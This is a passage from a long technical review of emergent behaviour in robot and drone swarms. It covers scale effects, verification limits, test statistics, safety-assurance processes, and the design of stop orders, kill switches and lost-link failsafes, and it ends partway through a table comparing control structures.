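Vicsek and colleagues thought order faded smoothly to zero. Grégoire and Chaté ran larger simulations for *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* (2004) and found a sudden jump, which they said smaller simulations had hidden. They also added a force that normally held the group together. Near the threshold, groups of 4,096 particles started moving without breaking up, but groups of 16,384 split into several parts. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reviews the debate and reports a smooth change with up to 131,044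 slow-moving particles.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, the threshold shifts with the size of the group. Large groups can break up under conditions where small ones hold together, so a successful test with 50 robots is weak evidence of how 5,000 will behave. Engineers can still use simulations to estimate the threshold for the size they plan to fly, and keep the swarm well away from it.

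### The same settings, a different shape

Restoring an old setting may not restore a swarm's old behaviour, as the model of animal groups mentioned earlier suggests. In *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, which presents the model, Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002) simulated 100 animals that moved away from any neighbour within 1 unit, aligned with neighbours out to a second radius, and moved towards those further out. The researchers widened the alignment radius step by step, giving the group 2,000 time steps to adjust at each value, and then narrowed it again.

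| Alignment radius | Shape while widening | Shape while narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loose cluster | Loose cluster |
| 2 | Rotating ring | Group travelling in one direction |
| 3.5 | Group travelling in one direction | Group travelling in one direction |

The individuals had no memory of the group's earlier shapes, but their current positions and headings were enough to keep it in its old pattern. More generally, the same interactions between individuals can produce several stable group behaviours (Couzin, 2009).

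Suppose a fire service wants drones with these rules to circle a burning building. If the drones are already travelling in one direction, setting the radius to 2 will not make them form a ring. The operator has to reduce the radius until the group collapses into a cluster, and then increase it again. Operators therefore need to know the swarm's current shape to predict what a command will do. People can often recognise that shape even when they cannot predict what it will lead to. The starting state also matters in testing, because testers who begin every run from random headings may see only one of the shapes that a setting allows.

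### Why checking each robot is not enough

Verbruggen notes that engineers can verify that every robot meets its specification, but this does not verify how the group behaves. For example, robots that must stop whenever another is within a metre could each pass a test of that rule, but two that met in a doorway would both wait there forever.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied a robot cloakroom in which five robots wandered at random around an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers to pick up and bring to one side. In simulations, the robots spent more time avoiding collisions than searching, picking up or delivering. The researchers warned that this could lead to livelock, where robots keep moving but get no work done.

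Some requirements carry over from the individual robot to the group. If each robot is limited to half a metre a second, no robot in the swarm will exceed that speed, however they interact. Requirements such as keeping a doorway clear are more difficult because they depend on where several robots are at once.

To check such a requirement completely, engineers have to consider every combination of the robots' states. A cloakroom robot has six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding a collision during each of these. Not counting their positions, five robots have 6⁵, or 7,776, joint states, and fifty have about 8 × 10³⁸.

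### Model checking, and proofs for any number of robots

In model checking, a program explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach. If the model can break a requirement, the program produces a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. This is more thorough than testing, because tests and simulations cover only particular instances of a swarm's behaviour, as *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out.

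Model checking quickly becomes impractical as robots are added. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that Dixon, Winfield and Fisher considered swarms of only two or three robots, and *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* reports that later experiments in the same line of work were feasible only with fewer than four robots.

*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) models three robots on an eight-by-eight grid. They follow the alpha algorithm, in which a robot that loses a radio connection turns round if too few connections remain. The model checker found a run in which all three robots end up moving south forever and one never reconnects. A test of limited length could not have shown that the robot never reconnects.

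The paper also shrinks the problem by describing the robots' positions relative to one another, since moving the whole group one square over does not change its pattern. As a rough calculation, a robot that can be on any of 64 squares and face four ways has 256 states, so three robots have about 17 million joint states and four have about 4.3 billion. Using one robot as the reference point divides the number of joint states by at most 256, which saves about as much as leaving out one robot.

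Even a complete check of swarms of three, four and five robots does not prove anything about a swarm of six. Engineers would prefer a single proof that covers swarms of every size, but no general method can produce one for all possible rules. The mathematician John Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation. Bedau explains that, as a result, no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether the grid will ever settle. The cells are in effect identical robots that react to their eight neighbours, so the same limit applies to any method meant to cover all local rules and any number of robots.

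Proofs about particular rules are still possible. Choi and colleagues proved that an auction ends without conflicts for any number of bidders. Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed a method for the alpha algorithm that calculates the ratio of faulty to working robots. But such proofs take skill and hold only under their assumptions, and changing a rule may mean starting again.

### From the simulation to the real room

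Abeywickrama and colleagues checked the cloakroom with 1,000 simple simulations and ten detailed ones that had realistic physics. They used the results to build models for a model checker, then ran five trials with real robots. Each run lasted 200 seconds. One requirement was that no robot should ever enter a zone in front of the fire exit.

The robots broke this rule in both kinds of simulation and in reality, so a fault in one simulator cannot easily explain the result. But the measured times were much longer in reality. On average, a robot was in front of the exit for 46 seconds in the detailed simulations and 73 seconds in the real trials. Two or more robots were in the buffer around it for 11 seconds in simulation and 44 in reality. The real figures are uncertain because the cameras lost track of the robots 10 to 21 per cent of the time.

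The robots' program had no instruction to avoid the exit, so the trouble was predictable without a theory of emergence. The forbidden zone covers 11.5 per cent of the floor. If five robots moved independently and were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, at least one would be in the zone 46 per cent of the time, or about 91 seconds out of 200. This estimate is closer to the real result than the detailed simulation was, but probably by luck, since it ignores the walls, the carriers and the robots' starting positions. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a radio beacon at the exit and programming the robots to keep away from it.

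### How many tests are enough?

Suppose engineers run a swarm 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1 per cent. A fire service that used the swarm once a day could expect three or four failures a year at that rate.

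| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Five real trials were therefore too few to show that the cloakroom was safe, although they did show that it was unsafe. Reaching the last row with real 200-second trials would take almost two years of continuous running. Simulations are much faster, but they measure the failure rate in simulation, which may differ from the real one.

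The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions of real use. Three hundred runs in calm weather give little evidence of how the swarm will behave in a storm, and runs that all begin from random headings may never produce a shape that appears only after a particular sequence of commands. Three hundred runs with 100 robots each count as 300 tests, not 30,000, because the robots in a run affect one another.

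When a test fails, engineers may struggle to reproduce the failure, since a small difference at the start can change the result. Verbruggen lists this among the reasons emergent swarms are hard to debug. Recording every random choice, message and sensor reading would make it easier to replay the run in a simulation.

### The AERoS process

Someone still has to decide which requirements to test and what evidence is good enough. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that existing robot standards covered the safety of individual robots but not hazards that arise at the level of the swarm. They proposed a six-stage process. Engineers define the scope, write safety requirements for the swarm, specify the data and tests they need, design the robots' rules, verify the resulting behaviour, and test the swarm where people will use it. At each stage they add to a written argument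 that links the evidence to the claim that the swarm is safe, and they go back a stage if they find a problem.

The example requirements for a cloakroom are precise. Robots must weigh less than 3 kilograms and carry less than 2. Within 3 metres of a visitor, they must move at less than 0.25 metres a second. There must be fewer than one high-speed collision in a day of faultless operation. Other requirements cover partial failure, such as that if half the robots develop a certain motor fault, the number standing still must rise by less than 10 per cent.

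A precise requirement can still be hard to demonstrate. The cloakroom would need about 300 days without a high-speed collision to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such collisions happen on fewer than 1 day in 100. Percentage limits can also have odd effects in small swarms. One requirement is that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots stand still away from the delivery area, but in a swarm of five, a single stationary robot is 20 per cent and breaks the limit.

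Another requirement is that everyone in the building carry a device that lets the robots locate them. The speed limit near visitors may well depend on these devices, yet this was the only requirement the researchers did not validate in simulation. They had also not yet worked through the whole process for a real swarm. AERoS is valuable mainly because it makes engineers state what the swarm must do before they test it, though it does not make the swarm any easier to predict.

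### Rules that a computer evolves or learns

Engineers often find a swarm's rules by trial and error, making small changes until the swarm does what they want. A computer can automate this search by simulating swarms with many sets of rules, scoring how well each swarm performs, varying the best rules and repeating the process. AERoS accepts rules that people design, copy from nature or evolve in this way, as long as the swarm meets its requirements.

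An evolved swarm is good at whatever the score measures. If the score counted only the jackets that the cloakroom robots deliver, the search could produce rules that send robots past the fire exit, because blocking it would not lower the score. The search can also produce rules that rely on flaws in the simulator, so the real robots may perform much worse. Engineers are more likely to notice such problems if the result is a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that a person can read, than if it is a neural network, which consists mostly of numbers.

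AERoS does not cover learning by individual robots. For this, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest using AMLAS, the guidance on which they based AERoS, which deals with components trained before use. But a robot that kept learning during its missions would, after a week, no longer follow the rules that engineers had tested. The same problem would arise if robots used foundation models to write new programs during a mission, as Strobel and colleagues propose.

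In their later work on the cloakroom, Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to reverse the usual order, with software that would start from the formal requirements and set up behaviours that satisfy them. If it worked, engineers would have less to discover by testing. They say a key challenge is designing rules that can respond to changing or hostile surroundings, where many people would want to use swarms.

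### "It cannot be predicted, so it cannot be controlled"

One argument against human control of emergent swarms has three premises:

1. The swarm's behaviour as a group is emergent.
2. Nobody can predict emergent behaviour.
3. Nobody can control what they cannot predict.

If all three are true, nobody can control the swarm. Hälterlein (2025) makes a recent version of this argument about military swarms in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*. He cites the US Defense Science Board, which thought it would be difficult to know in advance whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission. He concludes that neither a human supervisor nor pre-programming can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks. This is easier to defend than the claim that nobody can control the swarm at all, but no kind of swarm could meet a standard of zero risk. For example, most of the Melbourne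 drones ended up in the harbour even though they followed a fixed plan.

The first premise is true of only some decisions in some swarms, because drones may flock on their way to a district that an operator or planner has chosen.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what people want to predict. Bedau holds that anyone who knew the rules and all the external conditions could predict a weakly emergent state with certainty by simulating it. Outdoors, however, they would need to know every gust of wind in advance, so the premise is true in practice for the exact path of each drone. It is false for many other features. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether a random pattern in the Game of Life will soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid, but anyone can measure how often this happens by running enough random patterns.

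The third premise is too strong, because people only have to predict the behaviour that matters to them, and only as accurately as the task requires. For example, they can control the temperature of a room without predicting the path of any air molecule. A fire service that wants every street searched within an hour doesn't need to know which drone will search which street, but it does need to know that no drone will fly into the rescue helicopter. An accurate forecast of the drones' average behaviour doesn't help with that.

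The argument shows that nobody can control an emergent swarm by predicting every robot's movements. People may still be able to control the outcomes they care about, depending on how well they can predict averages, enforce limits and learn from test flights.

### Predicting averages

Engineers can predict a swarm's average behaviour by counting how many robots are in each state, without tracking individual robots. For fifty cloakroom robots with six states each, this reduces the 8 × 10³⁸ joint states to about 3.5 million. Abeywickrama and colleagues also wrote equations for how the average number of robots in each state changes over time.

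Suppose each of 60 drones is either searching or avoiding another drone. Each second, a searching drone has a 10 per cent chance of having to avoid another, and an avoiding drone has a 20 per cent chance of going back to searching. The numbers balance when 40 drones are searching and 20 are avoiding, because then an average of four drones switch each way every second. If the drones switch independently, the number avoiding will be between 13 and 27 about 95 per cent of the time. With 6,000 drones and the same chances, that range would be about 1,930 to 2,070, so the proportion avoiding is easier to predict in a larger swarm.

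However, drones in a flock do not switch independently. One drone's swerve can make its neighbours swerve, so the real numbers may vary much more, especially near a threshold like the one Vicsek and colleagues found. If the operator packs 6,000 drones into the space of 60, each drone's chance of having to avoid another also rises, and engineers have to measure that chance again. The counts also don't include positions, so a forecast that 20 drones will be avoiding one another is accurate whether they are scattered over the town or all stuck in front of the hospital.

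### Limits that hold whatever the pattern

Engineers can guarantee some limits on a swarm's behaviour without predicting its shape. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres a second and can slow down by 5 metres a second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. A half-second reaction delay adds 5 metres, and a possible position error of 2 metres adds 2 more. The command to brake must therefore come at least 17 metres before the edge of the drone's permitted area. If every drone follows this rule, the swarm stays inside the area whether it forms a ring, a cluster or several groups, however many drones it has.

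Spacing works similarly but involves two drones. If they fly straight towards each other and both follow the rule, each needs 17 metres to stop, so they have to start braking when they are 34 metres plus the required gap apart. To keep the swarm within both limits, the control software can permit only moves after which a drone could still stop safely. If all the drones start in safe positions, no sequence of permitted moves can break either limit, and this can be proved without predicting the pattern the swarm will form.

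The proof requires working brakes, accurate sensors and wind weak enough for the motors to resist, so a spacing rule would not have kept the Melbourne drones in the air. It is also better suited to drones that can hover than to fixed-wing aircraft, which have to keep moving.

Limits on each robot can also make failures less harmful. At the maximum weights in AERoS, a loaded cloakroom robot moving at 0.25 metres a second has about as much kinetic energy as a one-kilogram bag dropped from 1.6 centimetres. But limits can only rule out certain behaviours. Sixty drones that all stop to let one another pass would satisfy the limits on area and spacing without searching anything, so engineers still need tests or forecasts of averages to know whether the swarm will do its job.

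### Flying real flocks

The best practical evidence that emergent swarms can be reliable comes from outdoor flights of 50 to 100 drones by Vásárhelyi and his team. The control was stable in bird-like flocks and in dense air traffic, and also in simulations with up to 5,000 drones. The real drones had to cope with wind and imperfect position data, which simple simulations leave out, so the flights count against the claim that emergent behaviour is too erratic to use.

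Vásárhelyi does not give the number of flights or failures, so his results do not show how rare failures are. The largest simulated group was also at least fifty times the size of the largest real one, and group size can change behaviour. Vásárhelyi recommends using local decisions only where they bring a clear benefit.

### When two swarms meet

Predictions about a swarm can fail when it meets another one. Verbruggen considers emergence even more of a problem when swarms meet, and Hälterlein reports the concern that interactions between military swarms could escalate a conflict. Suppose the drones in one swarm move towards any drone they see nearby, and those in the other retreat from anything within 10 metres. Each swarm behaves well in its own tests. When they meet, the first may chase the second across the town, although nobody designed either to chase or flee.

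Forecasts of average behaviour are of little use when two swarms meet, because the probabilities behind them were measured with each swarm flying alone. Test flights with a single swarm do not help much either. Limits on area are more reliable, since each drone can obey its own boundary whatever the others do. Limits on spacing depend on both swarms. If a drone from the first swarm brakes after 17 metres and a drone from the second does not brake at all, they can still collide. But a drone caught between its boundary and an intruder that does not give way may have to break either its area limit or its spacing limit.

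Two centrally planned fleets could also collide if neither planner knew about the other, but their operators could exchange plans before launch and look for paths that cross. The operators of two emergent swarms have no such plans. They could agree on common rules for giving way, or test the swarms together in a simulation if each is willing to share its robots' rules. Two fire services might do so, but opposing armies would not.

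## Stopping or overriding a swarm

An operator may have to stop a swarm when it behaves unexpectedly or when a rescue helicopter arrives without warning. A stop order usually can't wait until the swarm has settled, as an ordinary command sometimes can. The operator also needs to know what "stop" will make each robot do, because a drone that stops moving is still in the air.

### Five ways to stop a drone

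*Architecture for Emergency Control of Autonomous UAV Ensembles* (Schörner, Wanninger and colleagues, 2021) describes a control station that lets one pilot intervene in a group of drones. The pilot can give any of five orders to one drone, a selection of drones or the whole group.

| Order | What the drone does | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds its position | A position fix and power | It may be in the way, and its battery runs down |
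| Recall | Climbs clear of obstacles and flies back to its launch site | A position fix, power and a clear route | Several drones' routes may cross |
| Land | Descends where it is | A position fix and clear ground | Someone may be underneath |
| Manual control | Follows the pilot's remote control | A good link and a free pilot | Nobody is watching the other drones |
| Switch off | Cuts its motors and falls | A link for the order | It hits whatever is below |

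Fixed-wing aircraft can pause only by circling. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes a flight of 50 small planes at once, with batteries that lasted about 50 minutes. The planes landed one after another. At one landing every 30 seconds, 50 planes need almost 25 minutes, so if the operator recalled them after they had all been flying for half an hour, the last few would run out of power before landing.

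During that flight, one plane behaved oddly, so the team manually took it out of the formation and landed it while the rest flew on. To override a single robot, the operator has to know which one is at fault. Schörner and colleagues marked their drones in different colours, but note that the colours become harder to tell apart as the group grows. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (2019) describes a box that Marshall and Everson built for the US Army Research Laboratory. It has a separate switch for each of eight drones and another that disables all eight, partly for cases where nobody can tell which one is malfunctioning.

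### When stopping does harm

The safe state for a ground robot is usually to stand still with its motors off, which takes no power. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that a robot with failed motors has little or no effect on the others in open space, though it can delay robots that depend on it. A cloakroom robot that obeys a stop order in front of the fire exit will block it, so a better rule would be to clear the doorway before stopping.

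A drone flying above people cannot reach a safe state immediately. It can hover for a while, but then it has to fly somewhere clear and land. If an operator cuts its motors, it keeps moving forward as it falls. If we ignore air resistance, a drone flying at 10 metres a second at a height of 50 metres would fall for about 3.2 seconds and land about 32 metres further on. An operator who cut the motors just short of a crowd could therefore drop the drone into it.

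Schörner and colleagues measured this effect on a small scale, with one drone that left its path at 2 metres a second. It came to rest 5.7 seconds after the fault began when the pilot ordered it to hold position. Cutting the motors brought it to the ground in less than 3.5 seconds, but it strayed about a metre further because a falling drone does not brake.

In a dense group, a stopped drone can also bring down others. In *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows*, Park, Mok and Au (2026) list four light shows since 2018 in which many drones fell. They warn that a falling drone can hit its neighbours and set off a cascade, and that the ground station cannot reliably predict a failing drone's path, even during a controlled descent. Pausing the healthy drones would leave some of them underneath the failing ones. They instead propose software that estimates where the failing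 drones may go and moves the others out of the way. They report encouraging results from preliminary experiments that used simulated data on falling drones.

Robots that depend on one another have to stop together. Schörner and colleagues tested this indoors with four drones in a line, whose task was to carry a cable that too much tension could damage. They introduced a software error that made some drones stop while the rest flew on. The pilot paused all four, moved the stopped drones by hand to restore the line, and then landed the group together. If the pilot had switched off only the stopped drones, their weight would have pulled on the cable. Even with the successful stop, one drone travelled 1.5 metres further than a stopped one, although the top speed was less than half a metre a second.

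### Does a swarm without a centre have an off switch?

Verbruggen reports that some researchers claim it may be difficult to abort a mission if an emergent swarm behaves dangerously. One argument for this is that a swarm with no single point of failure can't be stopped by acting on one point.

One way to stop a swarm is to switch off the machine that coordinates it. This does not work on a flock, which has no such machine. Even where a swarm has a leader, another robot may take over at once, as in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) and *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (2025).

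An operator can stop a swarm's robots without breaking the swarm's coordination. Each robot can carry its own stop rule and listen for a broadcast, just as office staff can respond to a fire alarm whether or not they have a manager. The three layers in Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that how a stop order reaches the robots is a separate design choice from how they share out their work.

Several decentralised systems use a single broadcast to command many robots at once. Chung and colleagues usually sent one broadcast to many or all of their planes, which then worked out their own roles. *Decentralized Collision-Free Control of Multiple Robots in 2D and 3D Spaces* (2017) describes robots that spread out without a central planner to watch for intruders. When they are all in place, one robot broadcasts a stop signal, and they all stop moving but keep their intruder sensors on. If broadcasting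 is impossible, they pass the signal from neighbour to neighbour.

Disabling a centralised swarm's single point of failure does not always stop the swarm. The drones in the Melbourne and Orlando light shows carried their own flight paths, so they would have kept flying if the ground computer had been switched off.

The rest of the argument mainly concerns opponents. Verbruggen counts the lack of a single point of failure as a military advantage because it makes a swarm harder to disable with electromagnetic weapons. Someone without access to the stop channel may have to stop the robots one by one. The operator's transmitter can also fail, so a spare makes sense.

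The stop rule should also keep working if the swarm software crashes. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor on separate hardware that can overrule the coordination software. Nobody has yet flown this design. Schörner and colleagues gave emergency orders their own radio channel, but the drone's flight controller still has to carry them out. Marshall and Everson's switch cuts power to the flight controller, so it works even if the controller has failed, but it can only make the drone crash.

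### What people have measured

Few studies have tested stopping a real swarm and measured the result. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent papers with new methods for swarms. Only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent tested more than three drones outdoors.

The researchers tested eight drones outdoors. Every half-second, each drone calculated the space it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the result. If that space overlapped with another drone's, the drone braked and hovered until the ground station gave the all-clear. To create conflicts, the researchers ordered all eight to fly to the same point at the same height. The drones detected all 140 forced conflicts, on average 3.2 seconds before a collision would have happened, and none collided.

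The 140 successes in this test are the best evidence that robots can stop themselves after a bad group order without a central computer telling them to. But even if the successes had been independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, and they were not independent, because drones in the same flight shared the same weather and radio conditions. The test also did not cover stop orders sent by an operator.

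Marshall and Everson did test stop orders, but only on the ground. Eight units on a bench responded within a fraction of a second, as did three in a field, one of them up to 664 metres away. The field test included only one actual drone, and its rotors kept spinning for about 2.5 seconds after the flight controller lost power, because the motors had a separate supply. None of these teams measured how long it takes to stop a large swarm in flight, or how many of its robots would miss the order.

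### How far the robots go before they stop

If the operator's transmitter cannot reach every robot, the robots have to relay the stop order. If the order passes over 12 links and each takes a quarter of a second, the last drone gets it after 3 seconds. At 10 metres a second, the drone has by then flown 30 metres. Braking takes another 10 metres, as in the earlier example of a drone nearing its boundary. The pilot in the first test by Schörner and colleagues took 1.2 seconds to react, which would add 12 metres, for a total of 52.

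Lost messages increase the time an order takes to reach the whole chain. In the tests by Phillips and colleagues, only about 60 per cent of messages arrived. At that rate, if each drone repeats the order every quarter of a second until the next one receives it, each link takes 0.42 seconds on average. The order then takes 5 seconds to reach the last drone, which flies 50 metres in that time instead of 30.

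How quickly an order spreads depends more on the number of links between robots than on the number of robots. *Diffusion of Information in Robot Swarms* (2011) gives a formula for messages that spread like an infection. If every robot that has the order tells three others in each round, the number of informed robots quadruples, so five rounds are enough for 1,000 robots. But this requires each robot to keep finding neighbours that have not heard the order, and drones strung out along a river may each reach only the next one.

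A relayed order can also cause collisions. Suppose drones are flying in single file, 2 metres apart, and the order to brake reaches the front one first. Each drone starts to brake a quarter of a second after the one ahead and flies 2.5 metres further, which is more than the gap between them. The operator can prevent this by ordering all the drones to brake at a set time, such as four seconds from now, using clocks synchronised by GPS. Every drone then flies 40 metres before it brakes, but they keep their spacing. This would suit robots that are carrying something together, but it would be a bad choice if the front drone were about to hit a wall.

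### Robots that miss the order

Repeating a broadcast helps, but a large swarm needs more repeats than a single robot. If each broadcast has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a drone, the drone has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one of five, but the chance that all forty drones in a swarm do so is only 66 per cent. Ten broadcasts raise that chance to 99.6 per cent. These figures assume that each loss is independent, so they don't apply to a drone behind a tower block, which may miss all ten.

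The operator also needs to know which robots have stopped. When Marshall and Everson's eight units replied at once, the receiving radio might pick up only four of the replies, so some confirmation lights came on late even though the units had obeyed. *A Parallel Distributed Strategy for Arraying a Scattered Robot Swarm* (2015) uses a more orderly method, an echo algorithm. Each robot passes the message on, waits until it has heard from all its other neighbours, then replies to the robot that first sent it the message. When the first robot has heard from all its neighbours, every robot must have the message. Over 12 links, the replies would take at least another 3 seconds. If one robot has crashed, the replies never finish, and the operator learns only that something is wrong. A reply also confirms only that a robot has received the order. The robot may still be unable to stop, as when the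 Melbourne drones could not hold position in the wind.

A divided network is more dangerous than a single robot missing an order, because the robots cut off from the order can keep working as a group. Chung and colleagues flew their planes in two groups of 25 and measured weaker links between the groups than within them. When half the planes were airborne and the rest were still on the ground, almost no messages passed between the two halves. If an operator could reach only one of two such groups, the other might carry on and even take over the stopped group's work.

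### False stop orders

If a swarm obeys every stop order it receives, anyone who can imitate the operator can stop it. Giacomossi and colleagues class unauthorised control of a swarm as catastrophic, alongside a collision between several drones, and set a target of less than one case per billion flight hours. Signed orders, like those for a consensus swarm, would let the robots reject forgeries. Each order should also include a number or a time so that nobody can record a genuine stop order and replay it later.

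Strict checks might make a robot reject a real order in an emergency if, for example, its clock is wrong. The designer could require more proof for orders that can do more damage. A robot might accept any plausible order to pause but cut its motors only if the order has a valid signature. This would leave the swarm open to nuisance pauses, but for a search team those are probably better than drones that fail to stop.

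Operators can also switch a drone off by mistake. In the control station by Schörner and colleagues, the pilot has to press the motor cut-off twice, and a warning sounds after the first press. Marshall and Everson's box has a "revive" switch, but it restores only the power. The flight controller restarts in a disarmed state, so a drone switched off by mistake in mid-air will still crash.

### When the others work around a stopped robot

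Designers want a swarm to cope with robots that break down, but a robot that the operator has stopped can look like a broken one to the rest of the swarm. If the swarm assigns streets by auction, the other robots may bid for the stopped robot's street and send a replacement. If the operator stopped the first robot because of a gas leak in that street, the replacement will fly into the gas.

In some designs, the other robots may close in around a stopped robot or move it. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports simulations in which the group kept its pattern around members that had stopped. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (2025) describes robots that learn to recognise a stationary faulty robot by touch and collectively push it out of the way. This is useful in a narrow tunnel, unless the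 operator parked the robot there to block it.

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* summarises work by Winfield and Nembrini, who found that one robot anchored the whole swarm in place when its wheels failed but the rest of it kept working. Its neighbours still responded to it as a member of the group. An operator who paused one robot in such a swarm could unintentionally halt them all.

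Robots could avoid these mistakes if a stopped robot broadcast why it had stopped. "Broken, please replace" and "stopped by the operator, keep away" call for different reactions. A robot without power can't send either message, so the operator may also have to close the area to other robots.

### Limits that work without a link

Some controls still work when no order can get through, because the operator sets them before launch. A boundary limits where the robots can go, and a time limit sets when they must finish. Neither is enough alone, because a drone with only a 20-minute time limit could fly 12 kilometres at 10 metres a second, and a drone with only a boundary could circle inside it until its battery runs out.

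The operator also has to choose what a robot does when it reaches a limit. The drones in *SwarmNxt* (2026), a platform for research on fast-flying swarms, land if they leave a safe zone or if their position estimates become too uncertain. Landing makes sense in a laboratory, but turning back would usually be better at the edge of a flooded district.

A third control is the failsafe for a lost link. The control station regularly sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, and a robot that has not received one for a certain time assumes that the link is down. Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second and 40 per cent of them get lost at random:

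| Wait before the failsafe starts | Distance flown at 10 metres a second | False alarms per hour among 40 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 metres | About 900 |
| 10 seconds | 100 metres | 9 |
| 20 seconds | 200 metres | 0.001 |

With a poor link, a short heartbeat timeout makes the swarm useless, while a long one lets it go further without supervision. In the design by Giacomossi and colleagues, a drone returns to base if it stops receiving heartbeats from the swarm's network. If the network splits, drones that have lost the operator may still receive heartbeats from one another and so not return. To make them return, the heartbeat has to come from the operator's station, and other robots may relay it but must not generate it.

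### Continue or withdraw?

Once a robot treats its link as down, it can withdraw or carry on. *A Communication-Efficient Digital Twin Framework for PSO-Based Swarm Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance* (2024) describes drones that carry on. They search for the source of a leak, and if they lose contact with the server, they keep exploring with the last information they had, partly because a moving drone may come back into radio range. Marshall and Everson's kill switch also does nothing when its link fails, because otherwise a flat battery in the switch could bring down a healthy drone.

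When operators can't reach a robot, having it continue makes sense if the work is harmless and urgent. A drone that photographs roofs can do so for another ten minutes without much risk, and the pictures may save someone. But if a rescue helicopter arrives during that time, nobody can order the drone out of its way. The case for withdrawing is stronger if the robots can do something irreversible, such as dropping a load.

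Withdrawing when the link is lost also carries risks. An opponent could send the whole swarm home by jamming the link, and if the operator's transmitter fails, all the drones may set off for the same place at the same moment. Chung and colleagues gave each of their two groups its own failsafe location and assigned the planes in each group to heights 15 metres apart, which would reduce the risk of collisions. For search drones, a reasonable compromise would be to finish the current street, take on no new work, and return after a fixed time if the link is still down.

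### What the failsafe did in the Golden Horde test

Some robots can neither stop nor return. On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two small bombs that the US Air Force had modified to cooperate under its Golden Horde programme. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*, the bombs communicated with each other and identified the two highest-priority targets, but an error in loading the software prevented the instructions from reaching their navigation systems. Without updated targets, the bombs hit a "fail-safe target location".

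Verbruggen (2021) wrote in *Drone swarms* that the mission failed because the bombs hit the wrong target. This is compatible with the Air Force's account, since the bombs missed the targets they had chosen, though they did hit the fallback location. The failsafe worked even though the cause was a software error and not a lost link, which is an advantage of a default that applies whenever new instructions fail to arrive. However, it only determined where the bombs fell, and a location chosen before launch is safe only if nobody has moved there since.

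## Designs that mix central and local control

Vásárhelyi observes that the largest drone swarms, in drone shows and military operations, have central control. Researchers had long expected large swarms to organise themselves as bees do, and he writes that his own team "blindly believed" in decentralised swarms. The team founded a company in 2015, but customers for large self-organising swarms never really appeared. The company moved into drone shows and now develops software for controlling them.

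### Why the largest swarms have a central planner

Some of Vásárhelyi's reasons concern the operator. Under central control, a person decides both what the swarm does and how it does it, whereas the operator of a decentralised swarm decides only what it should do. Central control also makes it easier to find out afterwards why something went wrong. Drone pilots are used to machines that they fully control, and Vásárhelyi finds few willing to give up that control, especially when they are also moving from one drone to many. The other reasons are that drones that only follow instructions are cheaper, and that central control already works for several thousand of them.

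Much of this evidence comes from light shows, which are an unusually favourable case. They take place in a small area with a good radio link, and the drones have to be in exact positions at exact times. A search team in a flooded town may have a poor link and can't know in advance what its drones will encounter.

Vásárhelyi thinks local decisions are worthwhile when drones have to adapt faster than a planner or a person can. He would use them for last-minute collision avoidance, local conflicts, cooperative tasks that need constant adjustment and onboard processing of sensor data, and leave everything else to a central planner. The operator gives up little control under this fixed division, since the planner still assigns every task and route. But while it helps the swarm handle local surprises, it doesn't protect the swarm from losing the planner.

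### Leaders only where there is enough to do

Giving up central planning can greatly reduce performance. *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (2024) compared five control structures, from random wandering to predetermined control. The more centralised structures covered the area far more completely, evenly and quickly.

In *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024) found a task in which more centralisation did not always help. They simulated 25 robots in an area of 100 by 100 metres, where events kept appearing, mostly near the centre. An event disappeared once robots had watched it for a total of 200 seconds, so four robots could deal with it in 50 seconds. Each run lasted two and a half hours.

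In the decentralised version, robots wandered at random, went to any event they found, and joined other robots that were watching one. Each robot reported its events to the operator separately.

In the hierarchical version, a robot that saw enough events stopped and became a leader. Robots that came within range joined its "tree", either directly or through another member. Once a minute, the leader moved the least useful robot at the edge of the tree to a busier spot. Members left if they had seen no events for a while. The leader combined the tree's reports into one message to the operator.

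The hybrid version set a higher threshold for becoming a leader. A robot had to see at least three events at once, and otherwise it behaved as in the decentralised version.

| | Median wait until a robot saw an event | Messages to the operator per second |
|---|---|---|
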